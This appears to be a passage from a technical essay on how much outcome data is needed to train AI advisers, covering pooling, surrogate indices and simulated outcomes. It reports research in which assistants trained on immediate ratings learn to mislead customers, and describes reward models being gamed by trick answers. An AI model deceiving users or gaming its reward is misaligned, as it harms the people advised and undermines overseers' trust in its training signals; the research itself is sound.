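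## How much does pooling outcomes across people and kinds of advice help?

A developer that combines outcomes from many people can average them over all of a model's advice or over one kind of advice at a time. The broader average is more precise, but the developer learns less from it about which answers to change.

### One budget at three levels

Suppose a developer follows a million people, split equally between two models. The standard error of the difference is √(2/500,000), or 0.002 standard deviations. The trial has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.006 standard deviations, which for employment is about 0.3 percentage points.

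Suppose the million people ask for 1,000 kinds of advice, from finding a job to ending a tenancy, and the developer compares two answers within each kind. Each comparison then has 500 people per arm and can detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. Of the average effects from social-policy and medical trials, only the one for nudges in academic journals is that large, and selective publication inflated it. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 comparisons raises the detectable difference to 0.31.

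One response to one person produces one outcome. Even if the developer knew the exact employment rate among similar people, this outcome could not differ significantly from it. When half of people find work, an outcome of 1 (found work) or 0 (did not) is exactly one standard deviation from the average, and a result must be nearly two standard deviations away to be statistically significant.

| Comparison | Outcomes per arm | Smallest detectable difference (d) | In employment |
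|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 500,000 | 0.006 | 0.3 points |
| Two answers within each of 1,000 kinds of advice | 500 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| One response to one person | 1 | None | None |

### Sharing evidence between kinds of advice

A developer doesn't have to choose between one overall average and 1,000 separate ones. Suppose that within every kind of advice, the new answer names a specific next step and the old one doesn't. The benefit of naming a step is probably similar across kinds, so results for tenancy advice say something about debt advice. Partial pooling uses this similarity by pulling each kind's estimate towards the common mean:

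pooled estimate = m + w × (own estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here m is the average benefit across all kinds of advice, τ is the standard deviation of the true benefits, and s is the standard error of each kind's own estimate. The weight w has the same form as reward reliability but applies to whole kinds of advice.

With 500 people per arm, s is about 3.2 percentage points. Suppose m and τ are both 1 point, so w is 0.09. If the new answer appears to help people in debt by 9 points, the pooled estimate is 1.7 points.

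The next table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of three ways to estimate the benefit for one kind of advice.

| True spread between kinds (τ) | Own data only | Overall average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

When the benefits of different kinds of advice differ by about 1 point, partial pooling is far more accurate than separate estimates, but hardly more accurate than assuming all kinds have the same benefit. Pooling then gives the developer a good estimate of the average benefit but almost no information about where the benefit is larger or smaller. Partial pooling improves most on the better of these two alternatives when the true differences are about as large as the standard error.

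The developer can estimate τ by measuring how much more the results vary than they would from noise alone. If τ is 1 point, the variance of the estimates is 11 instead of 10. With 1,000 kinds of advice, this excess is about twice its own standard error, so the developer could barely detect it. With 20 kinds, the developer could not detect it.

Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, and online companies use it on A/B tests, which are randomised trials that compare versions of a product. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide for companies that run thousands of them. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) consider how a company with a pool of past experiments should make decisions. Like Manski, they object that a significance test ignores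 the size of an effect and the loss from a missed opportunity.

Partial pooling reduces the average error but increases the error for unusual cases. Suppose the new answer lowers employment among seasonal workers by 7 points, while τ and the average benefit are both 1 point. The pooled estimate for seasonal workers would average about 0.3 points (1 − 0.09 × 8), so the developer would usually conclude that the new answer helps them slightly.

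A reward model trained on outcomes also pools, without anybody having to define the kinds of advice. In its simplest form, it scores a response a to a prompt x by adding up weighted features:

r(x, a) = w₁f₁(x, a) + w₂f₂(x, a) + … + wₖfₖ(x, a)

If f₁ is 1 whenever a response names a specific person to contact, every record with such a response affects w₁, whatever the subject. Ana's outcome then slightly affects the score of a response to someone with a tenancy dispute. The score of the response she received is predicted almost entirely from other people's results.

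Sharing features helps more when there are fewer of them. If the features are the right ones, fitting k weights to N outcomes gives predictions with an average squared error of about kσ²/N. With a million outcomes, ten weights give a typical error of 0.16 percentage points and 1,000 weights give 1.6 points. The developer could get the same 1.6 points by averaging 1,000 outcomes separately for each kind of advice. Sharing features therefore saves data only if a few of them account for most of the differences in quality. A neural network has far more than 1,000 weights, but its training limits how freely they can fit the data, so the precision of its predictions is hard to calculate.

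The sharing also causes mistakes when a feature helps in one situation and harms in another. Naming a person to contact may be good advice for a job seeker but dangerous for somebody leaving a violent partner. If nearly all the records come from job seekers, w₁ will be positive, and the reward model will score such responses higher in both cases unless another feature distinguishes the two situations.

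### When advice suits one person and harms another

Statisticians call the average benefit of a treatment its main effect, and the difference in benefit between two groups an interaction. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the factor of 16 from a balanced trial. Suppose N job seekers take part, half of them engineers and half waiters, and half of each group gets one kind of advice while the other half gets another.

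To estimate the main effect, the developer compares two averages, each over N/2 people, which gives a standard error of √(4σ²/N), or 2σ/√N. The interaction involves four averages, each over N/4 people, so its standard error is √(16σ²/N), or 4σ/√N. This is twice the standard error of the main effect, the same ratio as for the gap between strong and weak Kenyan businesses.

Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In the running example, advice B would help engineers by 2.5 points and waiters by 1.5. Because the interaction also has twice the standard error, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Restoring that ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many people, so the trial grows from 19,600 people to about 314,000. With the original 19,600, it has only 10% power to detect the interaction, and any significant estimates would average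 more than three times the true value.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman acknowledges. If advice B helps engineers by 3 points and waiters by 1, the interaction equals the main effect, and detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect. If the advice helps engineers by 4 points and waiters not at all, the same 19,600 people are enough.

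In all three cases, however, the developer loses nothing by giving everybody advice B. With two equal groups, the best advice differs between them only if the interaction is more than twice the main effect. Detecting an interaction that large takes fewer people than detecting the main effect. The sample sizes recommended in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise depend partly on whether an effect reverses in the second group or only weakens.

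A large reversal is therefore the most harmful kind to overlook and the easiest to find. Suppose advice B raises employment among engineers by 12 points and lowers it among waiters by 8. The average benefit is still 2 points, so a pooled reward would train the model to give waiters the wrong advice. A trial with about 780 people could detect the 20-point difference between the two groups' effects, and one with about 1,200 waiters could show that advice B harms them.

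Small reversals are much harder to act on. If advice B raises employment by 5 points among engineers and lowers it by 1 point among waiters, about 8,700 people are enough to show that it affects the two groups differently. To show that it harms waiters, the developer needs about 78,000 waiters. Giving waiters advice A instead would then raise overall employment by half a point.

The developer also has to know which groups to compare. Otis and colleagues chose their split between stronger and weaker Kenyan businesses before they saw any effects, but a developer with thousands of kinds of advice can't plan each split so carefully. Twenty yes/no characteristics, such as whether a person has savings or children, define just over a million types of people. A million outcomes would provide about one for each type, so full personalisation would again mean judging a response by a single outcome.

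### Randomising the same person many times

Some health apps learn from one message at a time, which makes them the closest practical precedent for per-response rewards. In a micro-randomised trial, an app repeatedly randomises whether to send the same person a prompt. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, on 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, the app randomised whether to suggest some activity, and the researchers counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Each person could contribute 210 decisions, for a maximum of 9,240 across the trial.

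The researchers could manage with so few people because they used a method from *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015). People are sometimes unavailable for a prompt, such as when they are driving or already walking. If they are available half the time, the method calculates that a trial needs 42 people to detect an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations and 155 to detect an effect of 0.05. Liao and colleagues remark that such numbers seem "unbelievably small".

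The number of outcomes is still large. Forty-two people provide 8,820 decisions, about 4,400 of them at times when the person is available. The ordinary formula for d = 0.1 gives about 3,140 outcomes across two equal arms. Liao and colleagues' method needs somewhat more, partly because it allows the effect to rise and fall over the six weeks. It needs fewer people because the app can compare each person's steps after a prompt with their steps at other times.

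This comparison also means that correlation between one person's outcomes reduces the number of users needed instead of increasing it. For the assistant that helps each user with 20 job applications, whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the trial needs about 6,600 users if each user always gets the same kind of advice. If the assistant randomises the advice separately for each application, differences between users, such as working in a sought-after trade, affect both arms equally. Only the remaining 70% of the variance counts as noise, so about 690 users are enough. This assumes that advice on one application doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful if people reuse a good covering letter.

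Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, went further by adjusting its policy during the trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. An engineering fault spoiled the data from seven of them, leaving 72 for analysis. Twice a day for 70 days, the app chose whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time, and a connected toothbrush recorded their brushing. That makes 140 decisions per person and about 10,000 in the analysis.

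The algorithm used a linear reward model to predict how much a prompt would improve brushing. Its features included the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated this model with everybody's data, and the app then sent prompts more often when they seemed likely to help. Trella and colleagues expected people to respond differently, but they used one model for all participants because they judged that 140 noisy decisions were too few to learn a separate model for each person.

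To check that choice, they built a simulation from the trial's data and ran it 500 times with each approach. Simulated participants averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate models. The difference is well beyond chance variation between runs, but it is only about half of 1%. Separate models may have worked nearly as well because people responded similarly to prompts, or because prompts had so little effect that the rule for sending them hardly mattered.

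Trella and colleagues also tested whether the effects the algorithm learned were real, by rerunning it in simulations where prompts made no difference in a given situation and comparing the results with the actual trial. The algorithm appeared to have learned correctly that evening prompts helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, and that morning prompts didn't help engaged people who already brushed well. But for morning prompts to disengaged people who brushed poorly, the estimated benefit rose during the trial much as it did in simulations with no benefit, so some of the apparent learning was chance, even with about 10,000 quick rewards and one shared model.

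Micro-randomised trials measure the immediate effect of a prompt, which may not last. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with 93 students, messages may have increased step counts, but the effect declined over time. Finding out whether people benefit from having such an app at all requires an ordinary trial. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists one for Oralytics with 230 people, planned for January 2026 to September 2027, in which only one arm gets the coaching.

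People brush their teeth twice a day, the toothbrush records the result within minutes, and a missed prompt in the morning hardly affects the evening. By contrast, Ana's job search produces one result after six months, and if she is still looking then, she starts the next six months with less money and a longer gap in her CV. An employment adviser could randomise smaller choices, such as when to remind her about a deadline, but the results would mostly measure the effects of reminders.

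### Many small tests or a few large ones?

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) studies how to divide a limited number of users among many untested ideas. It shows that the best division depends on how often extreme effects occur. If effects are mostly of similar size, a few large tests are best. If the distribution has very fat tails, meaning that most of the gains come from rare and unpredictable successes, it is better to try many ideas on a few people each, because even a small test can reveal a huge success.

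For example, a developer with a million outcomes could test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 people each or ten ideas on 100,000 people each. Either way, it adopts the idea with the best result. The table gives the expected gain in employment under two assumptions about the ideas.

| True effects | 1,000 small tests | 10 large tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points | 0.25 points | 0.65 points |
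| One idea in 200 adds 20 points and the rest add nothing | About 20 points | About 1 point |

With fat tails, the developer should also shrink large results less. In the earlier partial-pooling example, the formula would reduce an estimated benefit of 20 points to 2.7, because it assumes that true effects are normally distributed. But if one idea in 200 adds 20 points, the same result is almost certainly genuine.

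Most evidence suggests that the effects of advice have thin tails, meaning that very little advice works far better or worse than average. The average nudge in government trials raised take-up by only 1.4 percentage points, and most of 1,000 ways a language model generates to advise a job seeker will be variations on the same few suggestions. The main exception is advice that removes a single obstacle, but an expert can often suggest such advice without a trial.

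But the developer can look for exceptions without losing much precision in comparing models. If it uses a tenth of the million outcomes to test 200 unusual ideas, with 250 people per arm, each idea that adds 20 points has roughly an 80% chance of being detected, even after a correction for 200 tests. With the remaining 900,000 outcomes, the developer can still detect a difference of 0.30 points between two models, compared with 0.28 for the full million. This seems worth doing, provided the ideas really are unusual and an expert has checked them for safety, since 250 people are too few to reveal rare harms.

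### Outcomes that arrive after the model has gone

Pooling more people doesn't make their outcomes arrive sooner, and a model may be retired before they do. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's full name. OpenAI set the shutdown of the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 for 11 December 2026, 16 months after that version's date. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on, so an employment agency that had trained one on its clients' outcomes would lose it too.

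Suppose a developer had started a trial on the day Opus 4.1 was released and enrolled everybody within a month. The last six-month outcomes would have arrived in early March 2026. If the developer then took three months to train and test an improved version, it would have finished around 5 June, when Anthropic announced the model's retirement. The last one-year outcomes would have arrived a month after the model was retired, and the three-year outcomes would arrive in 2028.

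A model is also the newest of its line for much less than a year. Anthropic's earliest listed retirement dates for five successive Opus models, from 4.6 to 5.5, are on average about two months apart, which suggests that it releases a new one about that often. If a developer releases models at that pace and measures outcomes after six months, its latest results will always be for a model about three versions old. Oralytics, by comparison, could update its policy ten times while one person took part.

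The delay does the most damage to trials that compare two models, which need the fewest outcomes. Such a trial can detect a small difference, but its result loses most of its value once the developer has replaced both models. Evidence that contacting former colleagues works better than answering advertisements can guide any later model that can give either kind of advice, until the labour market changes. A reward model trained on outcomes can also score a new model's answers, though its scores become less reliable as those answers differ more from the ones people received. A developer who wants results that stay useful after the models are replaced therefore has to compare kinds of advice, and each comparison needs thousands of outcomes of its own.

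## Can earlier or simulated outcomes stand in for final ones?

A developer that doesn't want to wait six months for noisy employment results could reward its adviser for something else, such as whether people get interviews, what experts think of the advice, or what happens to people in a simulation. Suppose one piece of advice beats another by 0.3 standard deviations on such a substitute but by only 0.05 on the final outcome. The developer then needs about 175 people per arm to detect the difference on the substitute, instead of the 6,280 needed for the final outcome. But it learns only that the advice changed the substitute. It would get the same result from advice that raised the substitute just as much and did nothing for employment.

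### Trading noise for bias

Suppose the developer converts its substitute into a forecast of each person's chance of employment, and estimates the benefit of advice B by comparing the average forecasts in the two arms. The average squared error of that estimate is

bias² + 2s²/n

where s is the standard deviation of the forecasts and n is the number of people per arm. In a randomised trial, recorded employment has no bias, but its standard deviation is 50 percentage points. Suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of only 15 points. The table gives the typical error of each measure (the square root of the average squared error), in percentage points.

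| People per arm | Recorded employment | Forecast with a 1-point bias | Forecast with a 3-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With a bias of 1 point, the forecast is more accurate than recorded employment up to about 4,550 people per arm (2 × (50² − 15²) / 1²). Beyond that, recorded employment is more accurate, because extra data reduce the forecast's noise but not its bias. With a bias of 3 points, recorded employment becomes more accurate at about 500 people per arm.

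Two measures with the same typical error can still lead to very different choices. Advice B is actually 2 points better than advice A, so a forecast that understates B's benefit by 3 points will on average show B 1 point behind. With 500 people per arm, a developer using this forecast would pick A in about 85% of trials, compared with 26% if it used recorded employment. With 5,000 people per arm, the developer would pick A almost every time. If the forecast understated B's benefit by only 1 point, the developer would pick A in about 15% of the smaller trials, and a larger trial would make that mistake less common. Choosing the better advice therefore depends mainly on whether the bias is smaller than the difference between the two, which is hard to guarantee when the difference is 2 points.

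### What a surrogate outcome has to capture

A surrogate outcome is an earlier or easier measurement that researchers use in place of the final one, such as tumour size instead of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) builds on a criterion that Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Prentice's criterion requires that, among people with the same surrogate outcome and the same characteristics before treatment, the final outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they received.

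Suppose the surrogate is getting an interview within a month. The criterion then requires that people with an interview are equally likely to have a job at six months whichever advice they got, and that the same is true of people without one. The table shows a case that meets the criterion and one that doesn't.

| | Advice A | Advice B, criterion holds | Advice B, criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
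| Get an interview within a month | 33.3% | 40% | 25% |
| Employed, among those with an interview | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Employed, among those without | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Employed overall | 50% | 52% | 52% |

When the criterion holds, the developer can compare interviews rather than jobs, which reduces the number of people needed per arm from about 9,800 to about 820. In the last column, advice B leads some people to former colleagues who hire them without a formal interview. Interviews fall while employment rises, so a trial comparing interviews with about 460 people per arm would reliably favour the worse advice.

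Interviews can mislead even when all of the benefit passes through them. Well-qualified people get more interviews and more jobs, so the 30-point gap in employment between people with and without an interview may overstate how much an extra interview improves someone's chance of getting a job. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme version of this problem. A subscription service makes a change that greatly increases use among customers unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among those very likely to. Average use rises, but so do cancellations, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

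In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs meant to improve an early outcome increased deaths. After a heart attack, some patients have irregular heartbeats that doctors associated with sudden death, so drugs that suppress those heartbeats seemed likely to save lives. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients who received one of two such drugs died over an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 who received a placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a gap of about four standard errors, and arrhythmias caused two-thirds of the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) says the drugs may suppress the mild irregularities, but concludes that doing so doesn't improve survival and can increase mortality.

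The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the surrogate didn't capture. A trial designed around the surrogate might also have been too small to reveal the harm. With 175 patients per arm and the same death rates, there would have been on average about 15 deaths with the drugs and 6 without, and about half of such trials would have shown no significant difference.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

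One early measurement rarely captures every way in which a treatment works, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. The method needs a set of records that contain both early and final outcomes, and a trial that has measured only early ones. Researchers use the records to fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early outcomes and people's characteristics. They then apply the model to everybody in the trial and compare the average predictions in the two arms. If the model is linear, this amounts to

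estimated final effect = γ₁ × (effect on outcome 1) + γ₂ × (effect on outcome 2) + …

where each γ is the weight that the records give to an early outcome.

The estimate is unbiased under three assumptions. First, who gets the treatment must depend only on chance or on characteristics that the researchers have recorded. Second, the early outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, people with the same early outcomes and characteristics must have the same average final outcomes in the records as in the trial, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

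Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. They tried to recover this result from the early quarters alone, using an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

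| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment in those quarters | Surrogate index's estimate for nine years (s.e.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points (0.7) |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true nine-year effect, while the early effect alone was nearly twice as large. The index also gave a more precise estimate than nine years of recorded employment, because it leaves out chance variation in employment after the sixth quarter. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in the standard error, though the standard errors they print imply a reduction of 40 to 50%. A 35% reduction gives the same precision as having 2.4 times as many people.

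With one quarter of data, however, the index's estimate was precise but wrong. Its 95% interval was about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below 6.4.

Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions because they had the full nine years of data. Among people with the same employment in the first quarter, those in the programme were still 5.2 percentage points more likely to be employed over the nine years, so one quarter of data didn't satisfy Prentice's criterion. With six quarters, the remaining gap was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than similar people elsewhere. This may have done little harm, because a gap that is the same in both arms cancels out when the arms are compared.

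A developer can't run these tests while still waiting for final outcomes. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, six quarters of Riverside data would be compatible with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A developer could use such an index for an employment adviser, but collecting six quarters of data takes a year and a half, and some models aren't available for that long. The index might also predict poorly for advice that helps people in a new way.

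Technology companies use similar methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a simple version, the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, and may multiply it by a conversion factor. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested ways of choosing a policy to increase revenue over 18 months. Choosing with a surrogate index detectably improved on the status quo, but choosing by the effect on revenue in the first one to six months did not. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from running more short tests outweighs the loss of reliability. That trade-off is sensible for a company that makes many small, reversible decisions, but less so for advice that could cost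 somebody their savings.

### Ratings of the advice itself

Experts can judge an answer before anybody acts on it, so luck in a person's later life doesn't affect their ratings. This is why about 41 independent judgments from raters who are right 70% of the time can replace thousands of outcomes.

Mistakes that the experts share still bias their ratings, though, and better ratings don't guarantee better outcomes. The AI tool in the Kenyan clinics improved physicians' ratings of care but wasn't proven to benefit patients.

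A developer can test its expert raters without running a separate trial for every pair of answers. For each prompt, it generates two answers, asks the experts which is better, and sends the person one of the two at random. Suppose the answers in each pair differ by 2 points of employment and the experts are right 70% of the time. Employment will then be 0.8 points higher on average among people sent the preferred answer than among those sent the other one (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2). Detecting this difference takes about 122,000 people (61,000 per arm), while testing 1,000 pairs separately would take 19.6 million. The pooled test gives only an average, so the experts could pass it while being right about job applications and wrong about debt. A developer could test a surrogate index or a simulation in the same way.

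### Showing raters a simulated future

Liang and colleagues try to improve ratings by changing what raters know. Foresight value is the benefit a customer expects from the advice, so an assistant can raise it by misleading her. Hindsight value comes from a world model, which predicts what will happen. If the world model doesn't see the conversation, the assistant's false claims can't change the model's predictions.

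In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an assistant talks to a simulated customer, who then makes a decision. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed. The simulated customer judges the service only after learning the result. Developers then train the assistant on these judgments in the usual way.

Liang and colleagues used three tasks, in which an assistant helped customers choose products, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistants were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played both the customer and the world model. They collected 11,000 preference pairs for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. In each pair, the same simulated customer dealt with two assistants and said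 which had served her better.

They also measured utility, a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that fails her requirement scores −1. If the purchase meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the best possible score is 1.

The next table gives results for the shopping task. The simulated results come from a Llama 2 assistant, and the results with people come from a Llama 3 assistant trained with a different algorithm.

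| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers' rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers' utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People's rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People's regret rate | 64% | 23% |

As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers became more satisfied, but their utility fell. The same happened in the restaurant and course tasks, where hindsight ratings substantially improved utility.

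The human study had 200 participants, about 100 for each assistant. The difference in utility was about 0.8 standard deviations, which a trial could detect with about 25 people per arm. People's immediate ratings favoured the worse assistant, but by only 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that would take more than 6,000 people per arm to detect. In this study the outcome was more accurate and less noisy than the rating because it depended almost entirely on whether the assistant told the truth.

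Hindsight ratings still left problems because, in most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the item she had bought. One assistant trained on these ratings told a customer about a suitable dishwasher for $950 but didn't mention another suitable one for $770. She was satisfied because the dishwasher met her requirement. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that showed customers everything, which is easy with a table of three products, but there is no such table of the jobs Ana could have had.

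Longer simulations would help, but the improvement may be slow. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks exponentially with its length, at a rate that depends on how much weight the person gives to later events. If someone values each month 2% less than the one before, events after a six-month simulation could still account for up to 87% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice.

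### What a simulation removes and what it adds

In a simulation, Ana can live through the same months in the same town twice, following advice A once and advice B once. The developer can then compare both outcomes, when only one could be observed in reality. Repeating both versions many times can remove almost all the sampling noise.

Giving her the same luck in both versions means the comparison needs even fewer simulated people. If the simulator assumes the first population described at the start, where advice B helps 2 people in 100 and harms nobody, it could detect the benefit with about 380 simulated people, each living through both versions. If it assumes the second, where advice B helps 12 people in 100 and harms 10, it would need about 4,300. A real trial needs 19,600 people in either case. The simulator's designers have to guess which population is closer to reality, but a wrong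 guess changes only how many simulated people are needed, not the average benefit of 2 points.

The remaining errors come from the world model. If it overstates the success of advertised vacancies by 3 points, advice A will appear better by 1 point. With a million simulated people per arm, the standard error will be 0.07 points, so the wrong answer will look certain.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to deceive, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Their results support this. Utility was 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model predicted the outcomes, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 for immediate ratings. But an assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. That risk was small in a shop where the world model only had to check a list of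 features, but predicting a job search requires assumptions about employers, competitors and Ana.

### Replaying a business from the same morning

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation in which today's decisions have effects weeks later. A language model buys stock for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. If a restaurant receives too little, it may order less in the following weeks. The simulator can restore any earlier morning exactly, with the same later random events, so researchers can see what a different decision would have led to.

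Bansal and colleagues used replays to test advice that models had written for themselves. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol ran short of a product and wrote itself a note to order more, but the model followed the note in only eight. When they replayed these cases with the extra orders placed, the business's net value for the quarter rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. An expert who rated only the notes would have approved of the diagnosis without seeing that the model usually didn't act on it.

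Replay also helps with training. Bansal and colleagues restored a morning from an earlier run and had the open model Qwen3.8-27B continue from there to day 90 four times. Each continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. All four continuations had the same history and faced the same random events, which would not be true of any four job seekers.

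After training the model on only 64 continuations, the researchers tested it for 12 simulated quarters on a business it had never seen. It lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. If the true difference is $1,489, a test would need about 55 quarters per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trained model did behave more consistently. It withdrew customers' protection against short deliveries about once a quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model.

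A noiseless simulation can still give misleading rewards. In another version, Bansal and colleagues rewarded profit in dollars and gave any run that crashed a score of −$65,000. When one continuation in a group crashed, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even those that finished more than $3,000 behind the original run. Over the first four updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, but stayed at 94% or higher with the yes/no reward. The two versions also differed in how they calculated advantages, so the crash penalty may not explain the whole gap.

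### Do gains in simulation carry over to people?

Both studies checked parts of this question. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority's preference every time. But ten scenarios are too few to rule out disagreement in about a quarter of all scenarios. The comparison tested only how customers judge a service, not whether the world model predicts consequences correctly. The main human study used real participants, but the researchers assigned their requirements and none of them had to use the product.

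Bansal and colleagues based customer demand on public data and asked wholesalers how they work. They also wrote the rules for how customers react to short deliveries and applied the same rules to all six businesses. Success at an unseen business would therefore show that a model had learned something general about the simulator, but not that real restaurants behave the same way.

A stronger test is to predict the results of real trials before anyone knows them. Published trials are less suitable, because a language model may have read about them in training. Many would also be too imprecise to show that a simulator is poor. A simulator could predict that the German job-search brochure had no effect or that it added three days of work, and either prediction would be consistent with the trial's result. Testing whether a simulator can rank advice takes many trials, or one pooled trial like the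 one for expert raters.

The most direct evidence would come from randomising real job seekers between the model trained in simulation and the model it started from. If the simulation predicts a gain of 4 percentage points in employment, a trial with 2,450 people per arm has 80% power to detect it. If only half of that gain carries over, the same trial has 29% power, and the developer needs 9,800 people per arm to get back to 80%. But the developer could train the model without real outcomes and use real people only for this final comparison.

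### Why training can spoil a good substitute

Before training, a substitute may predict final outcomes well, but it has been tested only on the kinds of answers the old model gave. Training then makes the answers that score highest on the substitute more common, whatever the reason they score well. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on adverts. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. But a misleading advert can attract more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product.

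An invented example shows how suddenly a substitute can fail. Suppose a model's answers differ in how they affect employment, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Their scores on the substitute also have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the scores and the effects on employment is 0.5. One answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as promising that an employer will reply. An answer with the trick scores 10 on the substitute but lowers employment by 3 percentage points. The developer generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score.

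| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking the trick | Average score on the substitute | Average gain in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −1.3 points |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | −3.0 points |

The trick lowers the overall correlation between the substitute and quality only from 0.50 to 0.45. A developer that checked 500 of the old model's answers would have a 39% chance of seeing even one example of the trick. The substitute would pass the check and work well under light selection, but it would reward the worst answers under heavy selection. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect because it keeps increasing the probability of whatever earns the highest reward.

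Bansal and colleagues met this problem when they first trained a model by rewarding each morning's decision about how many onions to order. The model's scores on these decisions rose, but the value of the business after 90 days fell. Onions share delivery fees, storage space and cash with everything else the wholesaler buys, and the reward for a single decision left out those connections. The researchers then switched to rewarding the profit from complete continuations. Similarly, an adviser rewarded for each interview could learn to send people to interviews for jobs they would never accept.

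Combining several substitutes makes such tricks harder. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring the time people spend on a website as well as clicks, since a misleading advert may raise clicks but not time spent. A developer can also limit how far training moves the model's answers from those used to test the substitute, though this reduces the possible gain.

Otherwise, the developer has to keep checking the substitute against new outcomes. If every answer came to include the trick in the example, detecting the 3-point fall in employment would take about 4,400 people per arm. The results would arrive six months later, and until then the model would give everyone else the worse advice.
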